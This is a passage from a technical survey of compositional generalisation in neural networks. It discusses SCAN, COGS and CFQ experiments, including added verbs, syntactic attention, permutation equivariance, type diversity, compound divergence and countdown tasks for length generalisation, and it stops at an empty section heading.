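Patel and colleagues also found that the more verbs they added, the closer the embedding of "jump" was to those of the example primitives, by all three distance measures they used. They offer this only as a possible reason for the improvement, and leave open why training moves the embedding. One plausible answer is that a network can treat three verbs as three special cases, but with 100 verbs and few commands for each, it fits the data better by treating all verbs alike. It would then have to use the same computation for "jump", even to produce its one-word output.

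The details of the data matter a great deal:

- In a skewed training set, a tenth of the example primitives had 500 longer commands each, three tenths had 10 and the rest had one. The models struggled. Most of these verbs were barely better connected than "jump" itself, so adding them to the vocabulary achieved little.
- When the number of commands per verb rose linearly or quadratically from one verb to the next, the models did well, even with fewer verbs.
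- With enough verbs, Transformers did well on about 2,000 training commands, less than a fifth of the original number.
- Larger Transformers overfitted and did worse on "jump", although models of every size were nearly perfect on the random split. A researcher who chose a model's size by its score on the random split would have no warning of this.

Patel and colleagues also trained a Transformer on 50 example primitives with 200 commands each, then continued training it on the original add-jump training set. When they let all the weights change in this second stage, the model did very poorly on the test. When they froze the encoder and decoder and let only the embeddings and the output layer change, it was nearly perfect. This intervention is better evidence than the distances. The frozen weights already apply "twice" to any embedding that looks like a verb's, so "jump" needs only a suitable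 embedding. The poor result with all weights trainable means that ordinary training on the original data can undo a solution the network already has.

In another experiment, Patel and colleagues changed the meaning of "jump" to WALK throughout the dataset. The word still appeared only once in training, but its action now appeared in thousands of outputs. A Transformer got almost everything right. This supports Lake and Baroni's explanation that the network succeeded on "turn left" because LTURN was familiar from other commands. It also qualifies the explanation about embeddings, since the loss on the single "jump" command is enough to push the embeddings of "jump" and "walk" together when both words require the same output on their own.

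The form of the one example mattered less than the number of verbs in training. When Patel and colleagues replaced the command "jump" with a single longer one, such as "jump twice", models trained on the original three verbs still scored near zero, and models trained on 100 were nearly perfect. When models learned ten words alone instead of one, the test grew to 77,060 commands, and the best Transformer got 94.5% of them right.

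Extra verbs also help outside SCAN. COGS, a dataset that pairs English sentences with logical formulas, has some words that appear in only one kind of sentence during training. They appear alongside 80 example verbs and 60 nouns and names, and transformers do well on them. When Patel and colleagues removed some of the supporting words but kept the training set at 2,500 sentences, accuracy fell. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) extends the point from words to sentence structures.

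This result seems to conflict with an earlier one in *Compositional generalization through meta sequence-to-sequence learning* (2019), where a standard sequence-to-sequence model still failed on "jump" after training on 23 fully composed primitives. The two results may be compatible, because accuracy in Patel and colleagues' experiments rose gradually with the number of verbs and depended on model size, so 23 verbs could be too few for one network and enough for another. Their results also varied a lot between runs with different random starting weights, though less as the number of verbs increased.

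Patel and colleagues argue that SCAN underestimates ordinary networks, which do have some of the necessary inductive bias. That seems right, and it seems to weaken Lake and Baroni's conclusion, since the 2018 scores look partly like a product of a three-verb vocabulary. But people in the coloured-circle experiment described earlier also had only three example words, and they got 82.8% of the instructions containing the isolated word right. Unlike the networks, they came to the task with a lifetime of language. Patel and colleagues' extra verbs in effect gave the networks a small substitute for that experience.

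Other researchers supply the missing experience by generating new training commands. Akyürek, Akyürek and Andreas (2020), in *Learning to Recombine and Resample Data for Compositional Generalization*, train a model to rebuild training examples out of pieces of other examples, keep the generated examples that contain rare words, and train an ordinary network on the enlarged set. The network could learn a new construction from as few as eight initial examples. They conclude that a weaker inductive bias than researchers had supposed can correct some failures of systematicity.

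Patel and colleagues object that methods of this kind can put composed "jump" commands into the training set, in which case the test no longer measures what it was built to measure. The objection applies to the score, though the method may still be useful. Such methods also have to assume which pieces are interchangeable. Akyürek and colleagues discuss an older, rule-based method that swaps fragments whenever they occur in the same surroundings. This works for "jump" and "run", but it can fail for strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The strings "aabb" and "aaabbb" suggest that "a" and "aab" are interchangeable, since both can occur between "a" and "bb". But replacing the first "a" of "aabb" with "aab" gives "aababb", which breaks the pattern.

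### Weight decay on the add-jump split

Some researchers have looked for a remedy by changing the training procedure but not the data or architecture. Weight decay shrinks a network's weights slightly at every step, which discourages solutions that need large weights, such as storing each training example separately. Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, studied when in training it matters. In the main task, a small Transformer had to apply two of eight fixed reshufflings of 16 symbols, one after the other. It trained on 45 of the 64 ordered pairs and was tested on the other 19. It got 91% of the test right with weight decay throughout training, 93% with weight decay only in the second quarter, and 15% with weight decay only in the first quarter, the same as with none.

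Ali then tried the same approach on the add-jump split, training a two-layer Transformer under four weight decay schedules: none, during the first quarter of training, during the middle half, and constant. Exact-match accuracy, which counts only fully correct output sequences, stayed at zero throughout training under all four. At the end of training, 49% of individual output symbols were correct without weight decay, and between 55% and 57% were correct with it.

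Ali argues that weight decay can only push a network towards a rule-like solution it is able to reach, and that small Transformers do not reach one on this split. The scores are consistent with that, but the experiment covers only one small model, half as wide as the one in the main task, trained for 12,000 steps. Patel and colleagues' Transformers also had only two or three layers, and they solved the same test when the training data contained more verbs. Limited depth alone therefore does not explain the failure, and three verbs may be too few for weight decay to help.

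### Separating what a word means from where it stands

A designer can build the assumption that "jump" is a verb like the others into the network, instead of supplying more evidence for it. In an ordinary encoder with attention, the state for each word also carries information about its neighbours. The state for "jump" in "jump twice" therefore combines the word with a context it never appeared in during training, and the decoder has to produce an action from that combination.

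Russin and colleagues split the encoder into two streams, in a design they call syntactic attention. The meaning stream turns each word x into a vector m by a single matrix multiplication, without looking at any other word. The syntax stream is a recurrent network that reads the whole command. It serves to decide how much attention α each word should get at each output step. The decoder then predicts action number i from the weighted average of the meanings:

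d(i) = Σ α(i, j) · m(j), summed over the words j

For "jump twice", the syntax stream should direct attention to the first word for two steps and then end the sequence. The meaning stream supplies JUMP both times, as it does for the one-word command. Russin and colleagues describe this as turning one problem outside the training distribution into two inside it, namely what each word means and how words of its kind are used.

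The model also computes each word's syntactic code from the states of the words on either side, not from the word itself. In a version with one recurrent layer, "jump" in "jump twice" gets exactly the same code as "run" in "run twice". But the code for "twice" still depends on the verb before it, so some information about the unfamiliar word reaches the decoder. That may be one reason the results were uneven. Over 25 runs on the add-jump split, most were near perfect and a few failed badly, with a median accuracy of 91.0% and a mean of 78.4%.

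| Model | Add-jump split | Length split |
|---|---|---|
| GRU with attention | 12.5% | 18.1% |
| Convolutional network | 69.2% | not tested |
| Syntactic attention | 91.0% (median) | 15.2% |
| Same, but the meaning stream sees word order | 42.3% | 13.1% |
| Same, but the syntax stream also feeds the output | 88.7% | 15.2% |

The last two rows show how Russin and colleagues tested their own explanation. Accuracy fell by more than half when a word's meaning could depend on its neighbours, but hardly changed when syntactic information could reach the output directly, as long as the context-free meanings were still available. Keeping context out of word meanings evidently matters much more than keeping syntax from directly affecting the output.

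The design assumes that each output symbol translates one input word, and that the rest of the command only determines which word. SCAN satisfies this assumption by construction, but much ordinary translation does not. The French for "tired" is "fatigué" or "fatiguée" depending on who is tired, and a stream that receives only the word "tired" cannot determine which form is correct. The design also does not improve performance on the length split, since the syntax stream still has to direct attention over more steps than it did in training.

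*Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions* (2019) describes a different specialised method that beat the human score of 82.8% on the isolated word in the coloured-circle language. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) explains why that method also solves the add-jump split.

### Building in the symmetry between verbs

SCAN treats its four movement verbs alike. If you exchange "jump" and "run" everywhere in a command, the correct output changes only by exchanging JUMP and RUN. In 2020, Gordon, Lopez-Paz and colleagues, in *Permutation Equivariant Models for Compositional Generalization in Language*, proposed to build networks that have this property whatever their weights. Let f be the network, x a command and g the exchange of the two verbs, together with the exchange of their actions. The network is equivariant if

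f(g·x) = g·f(x)

If x is the training command "run twice", a trained network gives f(x) = RUN RUN. Swapping "run" and "jump" in the command gives g·x = "jump twice", and swapping the corresponding actions in the output gives g·f(x) = JUMP JUMP. Because f(g·x) = g·f(x), the network outputs JUMP JUMP for "jump twice" without having trained on that command.

A single swap of "jump" and "run" is not enough for every test command, because it turns "jump and run" into "run and jump", which also contains "jump" and is missing from training. Rotating all four verbs solves this. If the verbs are arranged in a circle (walk, look, run, jump) and g moves each verb two places along, "jump and run" becomes "look and walk", which is in the training set. Because a SCAN command contains at most two verbs, at least two of the circle's four rotations always give a command without "jump". An equivariant network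 that gets all its training commands right must therefore get the whole add-jump test right.

That is a much stronger guarantee than extra verbs or separate streams offer, but it requires the designer to specify in advance which words are interchangeable and which action goes with each. Given that specification, even the training example for "jump" is redundant, because f("jump") = g·f("run") = JUMP follows from the equation. "Turn" has to stay out of the circle, since it adds no action of its own. The designer, rather than training, supplies the fact that "jump" is a verb, so a wrong list would give wrong answers just as reliably.

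The approach also becomes harder to apply as the vocabulary grows. Four verbs can be rearranged in 24 ways and eight in 40,320, so researchers use small sets of rearrangements, such as the rotations of a circle. With four rotations, each training command determines the answer to at most three others. *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) extends Gordon and colleagues' circle from four verbs to eight to handle a larger vocabulary. *Efficient Model-Agnostic Multi-Group Equivariant Networks* (2023) notes that attempts to fine-tune pretrained models this way had been limited to small sets, and offers a method that needs less computation, tested on a set of eight. *Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment* (2022) aims for stronger equivariance by adding a step that aligns outputs with input words, and this alignment stays the same when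 verbs are exchanged. This brings the design closer to Russin and colleagues' separation of a word's place from its meaning.

Swapping one verb for another never changes the number of actions in the output, so it can only turn a command in the length test into another command in the length test. Equivariance to verb swaps therefore cannot help with that test. Natural languages raise a different problem, because their words are seldom fully interchangeable. For example, "run" and "jump" both fit before "twice", but only "run" fits before "a company".

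## Why familiar phrases fail in new positions

In the add-jump split, a network must use a word it has barely learned. Loula, Baroni and Lake thought that failure on this split arguably reflected trouble learning new words quickly more than trouble combining known ones. In *Rearranging the Familiar*, they therefore built tests in which the network is well trained on every word and only the combination is new.

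### "Around" and "right"

The words "around" and "opposite" suit this purpose because they modify a direction, which in turn modifies a verb. A learner who knows "walk right", "walk left" and "walk around left" has enough information to interpret "walk around right". Loula, Baroni and Lake trained the LSTM that had done best overall in the 2018 experiments on four splits. Three splits withhold a phrase for all four movement verbs, and the other withholds it only for "jump".

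| Phrase missing from training | Actions in the phrase | Test commands | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "jump around right" | 8 | 1,173 | 98.43% |
| any verb + "right" | 2 | 4,476 | 23.49% |
| any verb + "opposite right" | 3 | 4,476 | 47.62% |
| any verb + "around right" | 8 | 4,476 | 2.46% |

The first and last rows both involve the phrase "around right". When training included "walk around right", "run around right" and "look around right", the network had no trouble with "jump around right". When training included no "around right" at all, it failed almost completely. The network could use the phrase with a new verb after seeing it with other verbs, but it could not combine "around" and "right" on its own.

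The training data in the last split help explain this. Loula, Baroni and Lake also dropped "turn around right" from the data, because accuracy was higher without it, so "around" was always followed by "left" in training. A network could fit these commands by treating "around" as an instruction to turn left and act four times, without using the direction word. The LSTM seems to have learned something between this shortcut and the correct rule. For "walk around right", it turned left instead of right on one of the four turns. Yet it correctly executed "jump right after walk around right", which contains the same phrase.

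The failures on "run right" and "jump right" matter because length cannot explain them. The network had also failed on the length split, but the difficulty of long outputs could explain that. Here it had learned to execute "run opposite right", which takes three actions, but often failed on "run right", which takes two. A person who understood the first command but not the second would have the kind of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn said native speakers never have.

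Length makes some of these tests harder. "Opposite right" and "around right" pose the same problem, but Loula and colleagues suspect that the second is harder because the network must repeat its steps four times. Accuracy fell from 47.62% on "opposite right" to 2.46% on "around right", and accumulated small errors would explain only part of that drop. "Around right" needs twice as many right turns, so if each turn were correct independently of the others and nothing else went wrong, accuracy would fall to roughly the square of 47.62%, or 23%.

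In a second experiment, the test was always "jump around right", and the number of other verbs that appeared with "around right" in training varied from none to three. One verb was enough for nearly perfect accuracy. Three example verbs had not been enough on the add-jump split, presumably because "jump" was unfamiliar to the network there, whereas here it had appeared in thousands of other commands.

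Loula, Baroni and Lake then supplied only some of that verb's commands. Accuracy rose to about 70% with 64 commands and peaked with 512. They concluded that the network was accumulating evidence about specific cases instead of working out a rule. That conclusion may apply only to their network. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) trained three other models on the same splits, including an LSTM with attention, and all three reached 100% after a single example.

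### A convolutional network on the same test

Architecture also makes a large difference. Dessì and Baroni (2019), in *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs*, trained a standard convolutional translation model on the split without "around right". Its best configuration averaged 56.7%, against 2.5% for the LSTM. The 56.7% is slightly optimistic because they picked the best of about 2,500 configurations, but the configuration that did best across all their splits still got 53.25%.

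The network that scored near 57% made errors at about the same rate whichever word a command contained. This suggests that it had not simply learned some of SCAN's rules and missed others. If it had missed the rule for "thrice", for example, its errors should have clustered on commands with that word. Dessì and Baroni, who checked the error rates, also found pairs of commands that differ only in the verb, where the network got one right and the other wrong, even though "run" and "walk" differ only in name in SCAN. It executed "run around right" but stopped too early on "walk around right". In the add-jump split, it executed "jump left after walk" but left out the jump in "jump left after run".

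Dessì and Baroni expected wide windows to help, since a network that processes several words together might learn whole templates. A wide window over the command did help, but the narrowest possible window over the actions gave the best results on "around right", even higher than the best score on the add-jump split, and they could not explain why. Networks with narrow windows tended to leave out steps, such as one of the four turns, and those with wide windows tended to turn the wrong way.

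These results show that a neural network can combine "around" with "right" without training on the combination, so the LSTM's failure cannot be explained as a limit of neural networks in general.

### Measuring how new the combinations are

Each of these splits withholds one kind of combination that its designers considered important. Keysers and colleagues wanted a measure that would apply to any dataset generated by rules. They call the basic parts atoms and the combinations compounds. They argue that a good test of composition has the same atoms as the training set, in similar proportions, but compounds that are as different as possible from those in training.

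They illustrate the idea with questions about films. The training set might contain "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test set "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?". Both sets use the same names, verbs and question patterns equally often, but pair the verbs with different patterns.

To measure the difference, let p be the share of each compound k in training and q its share in the test. The divergence is

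D = 1 − Σ p(k)^α · q(k)^(1−α), summed over all compounds k

Compound divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. The same formula gives the atom divergence, using the shares of atoms instead of compounds. The exponent α is 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds. To see why, suppose that "around left" and "around right" are the only compounds and that each makes up half of the test set.

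| Training set | D with α = 0.1 | D with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Half "around left", half "around right" | 0 | 0 |
| 99% "around left", 1% "around right" | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Only "around left" | 0.46 | 0.29 |

The second row, for α = 0.1, is 1 − (0.99^0.1 · 0.5^0.9 + 0.01^0.1 · 0.5^0.9). With α = 0.1, a compound that is rare in training adds little to the divergence, while one that is missing adds a lot. With α = 0.5, the two add nearly the same amount. For compounds, Keysers and colleagues care mainly about whether the combination appears in training at all.

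The atoms are the rules that generate the data, and the compounds are groups of rules applied together. A compound that nearly always occurs inside one particular larger compound gets a low weight, so that the measure doesn't count the same difference twice. An algorithm then creates maximum compound divergence splits by assigning examples to training and test one by one, keeping the atom divergence at or below 0.02 and making the compound divergence as high as it can.

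Keysers and colleagues built a dataset for this method, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ). It pairs 239,357 English questions, mostly about films and the people who make them, with queries to the Freebase database. By their count, CFQ needs 443 rules, compared with 38 for SCAN. They trained an LSTM with attention and two kinds of Transformer on about 96,000 questions.

| Model | CFQ, random split | CFQ, maximum divergence | SCAN, random split | SCAN, maximum divergence |
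|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

One question that all three models got wrong was "Did a male film director edit and direct M0 and M1?", where M0 and M1 stand for films. The training set had 1,432 questions of this form with two verbs joined by "and", and 909 with two names joined by "and", but none with both. One model's query checked whether the director had directed both films and edited M0, but not whether he had edited M1. In the "around right" case, too, the model had seen many examples of each pattern but none that combined them.

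When Keysers and colleagues tested splits with intermediate levels of compound divergence, accuracy fell steadily as divergence rose. Compound divergence accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy, while the difference in length between training and test examples accounted for 11–22%. According to *-CFQ* (2020), the relation also holds for architectures designed for compositional generalisation. Keysers and colleagues concluded that compound divergence seems to capture the core difficulty.

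### Words and structures in COGS

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, objected that a split built this way need not correspond to any principled linguistic difference. In their dataset, each gap is one that English speakers can fill, and the withheld combinations never occur in training, not even rarely. The logical form that a model must produce for "A hedgehog ate the cake" is

*cake(x₄); hedgehog(x₁) AND eat.agent(x₂, x₁) AND eat.theme(x₂, x₄)

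There is an eating event x₂ whose agent is the hedgehog x₁ and whose theme, the thing affected, is the cake x₄. The asterisk marks "the". Each number is a word's position in the sentence, counting from zero.

COGS tests 21 kinds of gap between training and test data, with 1,000 test sentences for each. Eighteen are lexical, meaning that a word appears in a sentence structure that training showed only with other words. For example, "hedgehog" occurs only as a subject in training but as an object in the test. This is the add-jump problem in English, and *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes it as learning to fill fixed templates. The other three are structural, meaning that the sentence structure itself is new. Two of them nest phrases more deeply than in training, which also makes the sentences longer.

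The third structural gap involves nouns modified by prepositional phrases, such as "the cake on the plate". These appear in training only as objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", but in the test they appear as subjects, as in "The cake on the table burned".

Kim and Linzen trained a Transformer and two LSTMs. All three got between 96% and 99% right on ordinary test sentences, but averaged only between 16% and 35% on sentences that used combinations missing from the training data. Accuracy varied widely on the lexical cases. The Transformer got 99% right when a verb it had met only in the active voice appeared in the passive, but 31% when "hedgehog" moved from subject to object. Giving each isolated word 100 training examples instead of one raised the Transformer's average from 35% to 63%. The extra examples could not help with prepositional phrases in subjects, where every model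 scored zero, because those sentences do not depend on an isolated word. Kim and Linzen concluded that these models find it harder to combine structures than to place words.

The test may be harder than the problem children face, because children hear at least a few examples of modified subjects. In a collection of speech to children, Kim and Linzen found 13 prepositional phrases modifying the subject of a declarative sentence and more than 100 modifying the object. Whether people could generalize to modified subjects without any examples is an open question, and researchers disagree about whether it is fair to expect this of a network.

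Some of the difficulty comes from the format of the answers in COGS. Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) point out in *ReCOGS* that a model must reproduce the numbering of the variables exactly, even though the numbers have nothing to do with meaning. In training, prepositional phrases appear only in objects, near the end of the sentence, so their variables always have high numbers and their terms never come first in the logical form. The test requires the model to give these variables low numbers and put these terms first.

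Wu and colleagues changed a small share of the training sentences to break this pattern. They moved some objects to the front of the sentence and scattered the filler word "um" through others, and the Transformer's accuracy rose from 0% to 20.5%. Separately, they added participial phrases, such as "painting the spaceship" in "a leaf painting the spaceship", to both subjects and objects, and accuracy was 24.7%. When they also gave participial phrases the same label in the logical form as prepositional phrases, accuracy reached 82.7%. They attributed most of the earlier failure to the way COGS names variables.

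### Another kind of noun phrase

Moisio and colleagues doubted this explanation for participial phrases. If the numbering and order of terms were the obstacle, the Transformer should need only participial phrases in subjects, because they supply the low numbers and the early position. Participial phrases in objects should add nothing. To test this, they repeated the experiment and then removed the phrases from the objects.

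| Participial phrases in training | With their own label | With the same label as prepositional phrases |
|---|---|---|
| In subjects and objects | 32.0% | 83.8% |
| In subjects only | 0.2% | 81.8% |

Accuracy was 0.0% with the original COGS data, which has no participial phrases. Accuracy in the first cell varied widely between runs (standard deviation 17.6 percentage points), but the drop to 0.2% is hard to attribute to chance.

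The right-hand column shows the easier problem. When the labels are the same, "painting" acts like another preposition, so the training data effectively include subjects with prepositional phrases. It then makes little difference whether objects have them too.

In the left-hand column, the model has to infer that two different structures belong to the same category. If "a leaf painting the spaceship" occurs only as a subject and "a cake on a plate" only as an object, training gives no evidence that one can replace the other. If participial phrases occur in both positions, training shows that a complex noun phrase can move between them, which makes it more reasonable to treat the prepositional kind the same way.

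Moisio and colleagues call the relevant property type diversity. A type is a category such as noun phrase or verb, and its diversity is the number of constructors, or rules, that build phrases of that type. "A cat" and "the mice" come from the same constructor, while "a cat on a mat" comes from another. Using different words with the same constructor adds no diversity. On this account, adding verbs to SCAN, as Patel and colleagues did, was a special case of increasing type diversity, because each verb is a constructor of the type verb.

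To test the idea further, Moisio and colleagues added more kinds of noun phrase to COGS. They used a slightly different logical form and ignored the order of its terms when scoring. Each row of the table includes the additions in the rows above it.

| Training set | Accuracy on prepositional phrases in subjects |
|---|---|
| Simple noun phrases, prepositional phrases in objects | 1.7% |
| + participial phrases in subjects | 6.2% |
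| + participial phrases in objects | 16.8% |
| + adjectives | 26.0% |
| + relative clauses ("a mouse that walked") | 55.4% |
| + plurals | 69.3% |
| + more verb tenses | 73.3% |
| + two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

The larger training sets have more text, so the first row is a control for the amount of text. It adds 60% more sentences of the old kinds, which made no difference. The tenses are a second control because they add variety to verbs but not to noun phrases. The four-point gain from them is less than half the standard deviation between runs. The table does not show how much each addition would contribute by itself because relative clauses, for example, were tested only after adjectives had been added.

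Adding more kinds of noun phrase does not fix every failure. Moisio and colleagues also used SLOG, a dataset that extends COGS with questions and relative clauses. The added variety raised accuracy on prepositional phrases in subjects from nearly zero to about 35%, but accuracy on relative clauses in subjects rose only from 0% to 1.8%. Changing the order of terms in the answers, without changing the sentences, also had a large effect on some of the tests.

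### Words and structures with equal diversity

Kim and Linzen's comparison of words and structures was uneven in one respect. COGS has about 400 nouns but only three ways to build a noun phrase. Moisio and colleagues used SCAN to compare the two on equal terms, with invented constructors at three levels:

- At the lowest level are verbs. The test word is "jump", as in the add-jump split, and the training sets have 0, 10, 30, 60 or 90 invented verbs.
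- The next level combines a verb with a direction, as "opposite" does. "Opposite" is the test case, and training includes it only in "walk opposite right". The sets have 0, 1, 10, 30, 60 or 90 invented alternatives, such as "avaa", where "walk avaa left" means LTURN WALK LTURN LTURN.
- At the highest level, a word rearranges or repeats three phrases. One such word is the test case, and the sets have 0, 4, 8 or 16 others in addition to two that are always present. Only 27 arrangements are possible.

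The combinations of these numbers give 120 training sets of roughly equal size, and Moisio and colleagues trained 14 small Transformers on each. Accuracy on a level's test was between 0% and 3% when the training set had little diversity at that level, and between 60% and 90% when it had a lot. Accuracy on the two structural tests followed much the same pattern as on the test with "jump".

Adding variety to one kind of word sometimes affected accuracy on another. With 10 extra verbs, going from 0 to 90 invented alternatives to "opposite" raised accuracy on "jump" from 3% to 14%, but with 90 extra verbs, the same change lowered it from 93% to 76%. Since the training sets were all about the same size, more alternatives meant fewer examples of each.

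The SCAN experiment is good evidence that structures are not inherently harder than words. However, each invented structure is marked by a single word, whereas prepositional phrases in COGS can begin with "in", "on" or "beside". Learning what "opposite" does from one example is therefore partly like learning a new word. Moisio and colleagues also used only Transformers, with one set of training settings per experiment.

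These experiments did not vary the number of directions, which is the relevant variable in the "around right" test. SCAN has only two directions, so a network trained on "around left" has seen only one direction after "around". If type diversity is what matters, this is about as hard as such a test can be, and adding invented directions that occur with "around" to the training data should make it easier.

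### The dispute over compound divergence

Adding constructors to the training set also raises its compound divergence from the test set. In the SCAN variants, accuracy therefore rose with compound divergence, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.96 at the three levels. Keysers and colleagues had found the opposite, and Moisio and colleagues conclude that the measure is too vague to be a general test of how compositional a split is.

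The formula shows how both results can be true. Suppose again that training and test consist of the same two compounds in equal shares, so that D is 0. If nine-tenths of the training set is then replaced with constructions that never appear in the test, the share of each original compound in training falls from 0.5 to 0.05. D rises to 1 − 0.1^0.1, or about 0.21, although training still contains everything in the test. Compound divergence therefore rises when training lacks a combination that appears in the test, which makes the test harder. It also rises when training includes combinations that don't appear in the test, which can make the test easier by showing the network which phrases are interchangeable.

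Keysers and colleagues mostly avoided the second situation by keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02, since new constructors are also new atoms. Moisio and colleagues' experiments do not overturn the earlier finding about different ways of dividing one dataset, but they do count against the broader claim that compound divergence captures the core difficulty, because accuracy went from almost nothing to as much as 90% on the same test commands.

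## Why models fail on longer sequences

In the "around right" tests, training included outputs as long as any in the test, since "walk around left thrice and walk around left thrice" needs 48 actions. In the length split, training outputs have at most 22 actions and test outputs have at least 24. A model can fail there even if it interprets every word correctly. It may stop too soon, make errors at positions it never reached in training, repeat an action sequence the wrong number of times, or have learned a rule that works only up to a certain length. Exact-match accuracy doesn't distinguish these failures, so researchers have needed other experiments to tell them apart.

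### A command that is two actions too long

"Jump around left thrice" needs 24 actions, LTURN JUMP twelve times, so it is one of the phrases that the length split keeps out of training. The training set nevertheless has plenty of evidence about its parts:

| Training command | Actions | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| "jump around left" | 8 | the phrase that must be repeated |
| "jump around left twice" | 16 | the phrase can be repeated |
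| "jump left thrice" | 6 | "thrice" works with "jump" |
| "turn around left thrice" | 12 | "thrice" works with "around left" |
| "jump around left twice and jump left thrice" | 22 | the phrase can be part of the longest outputs |

The first 16 actions of "jump around left thrice" are also the complete output of "jump around left twice", the most similar training command. The model has to begin a third round where that output ends, continue past the longest training output, and stop after exactly 24 actions.

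### Stopping too soon

By a count based on the grammar, 576 training commands require exactly 22 actions, and none requires more. The correct symbol at step 23 is therefore the end symbol in every training example that reaches that step. Training on these examples raises the score of the end symbol at that step and lowers the score of every action. A model that learned to stop at step 23 regardless of the command would make no mistakes there in training, but it would get every test command wrong. A model that learned to stop when the command is complete would fit the training data equally well, so inductive bias determines which rule a model learns.

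Lake and Baroni forced outputs to the correct length, which helped their best GRU far more than their overall best LSTM. This method may underestimate the harm from learning to predict when to stop, because that training also changes a network's internal states, and overruling the end symbol at test time doesn't undo those changes.

### Positions that training never reached

Attention takes a weighted average of states, which doesn't depend on their order, so a Transformer needs separate information about each symbol's position. One way to provide it is to learn a vector for each position and add it to the embedding of the symbol there. In the length split, the decoder takes at most 23 steps in training, for 22 actions and the end symbol. The vectors for later positions never affect the loss, so their gradient is zero and they keep their random initial values. To produce 48 actions and the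 end symbol at test time, the decoder has to use 26 of these untrained vectors.

Other designs compute position information from a formula that gives a code for every position. Rotary encoding, for example, rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that grows with position, so the comparison depends on the distance between two symbols. But the network still learns its weights only from the distances in its training data.

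Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, show what a guarantee would have to assume. They study an idealised Transformer with no limit on input length. If its position vectors could be anything, the vector at position one million could change the model's behaviour there, and no shorter training string would reveal it. They therefore require the vectors to repeat with some period Δ,

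p(i) = p(i + Δ)

and they require any other effect of position to depend only on the distance between two symbols and to vanish beyond a fixed distance. With Δ = 4, position 24 has the same vector as position 20, which training does cover.

They tested the role of the period by training one-layer Transformers to average the symbols at every p-th position of a string. As the test strings grew longer, the error rose and then levelled off. Longer training strings lowered the level it reached, and larger values of p raised it.

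Untrained positions cannot explain every failure on long outputs, because the recurrent networks of 2018 had no position codes and also failed. A control experiment by Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, supports this. They trained six-layer Transformers with rotary encoding to add numbers written with their digits reversed, and the models did not generalise beyond the training length. They then added a second task with longer inputs in the same format, where the answer was a copy of the first number. This trained the models on later positions, but their addition still did not generalise to longer numbers.

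### Losing count of repetitions

Jiang and Bansal (2021), in *Inducing Transformer's Compositional Generalization Ability via Auxiliary Sequence Prediction Tasks*, found that a Transformer can miscount repetitions even when the output is not too long. They used one of the SCAN splits with maximum compound divergence. Its training set has "jump around left thrice" but no command in which "twice" follows "around left". "Jump around left twice" therefore has a shorter output than a very similar training command, but the Transformer often produced the output for "thrice". Sometimes it wrote LTURN JUMP eleven times, which is wrong for either command. It got 7.66% of the test set right on this split and 0% on the length split, where "thrice" is the missing case.

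*Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions* describes a design that separates a word's meaning from its role in the command. A Transformer version of this design handled individual words well, scoring 95.82% on the add-jump split.

Jiang and Bansal then trained the same model to predict two countdowns along with the actions. One gives the number of repetitions still to come after the current one, and the other gives the number of actions left in the current repetition. For "jump around left thrice" they run as follows:

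| Repetition | Actions | Repetitions to come | Actions left in this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | LTURN JUMP, four times | 2 2 2 2 2 2 2 2 | 7 6 5 4 3 2 1 0 |
| Second | LTURN JUMP, four times | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 7 6 5 4 3 2 1 0 |
| Third | LTURN JUMP, four times | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 7 6 5 4 3 2 1 0 |

If a command joins two phrases with "and" or "after", the countdowns for the phrase following that word are higher by 3 and 8, so that the model can tell the phrases apart. The model is given the correct countdowns only in training. At test time it predicts them one step at a time, using its own earlier predictions as input.

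Accuracy on the length split rose from 0% to 100% in all five runs. The worked example suggests why. At the first step, the model has to predict 2 and 7. In training, 2 occurs only with "thrice" and 7 only with "around" and a movement verb, so the model can get each number from a different part of the command, even though the pair is new. After that, the next symbol depends on the current pair of numbers, not on how many steps have passed. The output ends when both numbers reach 0, as it does for "jump around left twice".

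The model needs both countdowns, as Jiang and Bansal showed by removing them in turn:

| Countdowns in training | Accuracy on held-out commands of the length split |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00% |
| Repetitions to come | 0.77% |
| Actions left in the current repetition | 24.59% |
| Both | 100.0% |

The model needs both countdowns, because the second does not determine whether to start another repetition or stop when the count reaches 0, and the first does not track the model's position within a repetition.

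The countdowns did not change the position codes, and the longest training output still had 22 actions, yet the model produced 48-action outputs correctly. So at least this model could overcome untrained positions and a tendency to stop early.

The amount of data mattered less than whether it came with countdowns. When the model trained on 849 commands, 5% of the training set, all with countdowns, it got 99.69% of held-out commands right. When it trained on the whole set but only 5% of the commands had countdowns, accuracy fell to 60.48%. Jiang and Bansal believe that the extra commands strengthened the model's tendency to memorise whole commands. Those commands may also have taught it to produce actions without using a countdown.

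A program that knows SCAN's grammar writes the countdowns, so the training data contain the structure that the length split is meant to make a model discover. Jiang and Bansal acknowledge that countdowns for natural language would require an approximate grammar or human annotators. On gSCAN, a related task where commands refer to objects in a grid, countdowns raised accuracy on new combinations of verbs and adverbs from 13.99% to only 28.03%. The SCAN result shows that a small Transformer can represent a rule that works at every length in the test, but it gives no reason to expect that the Transformer would find the rule from commands and actions alone.

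### Rules that run out

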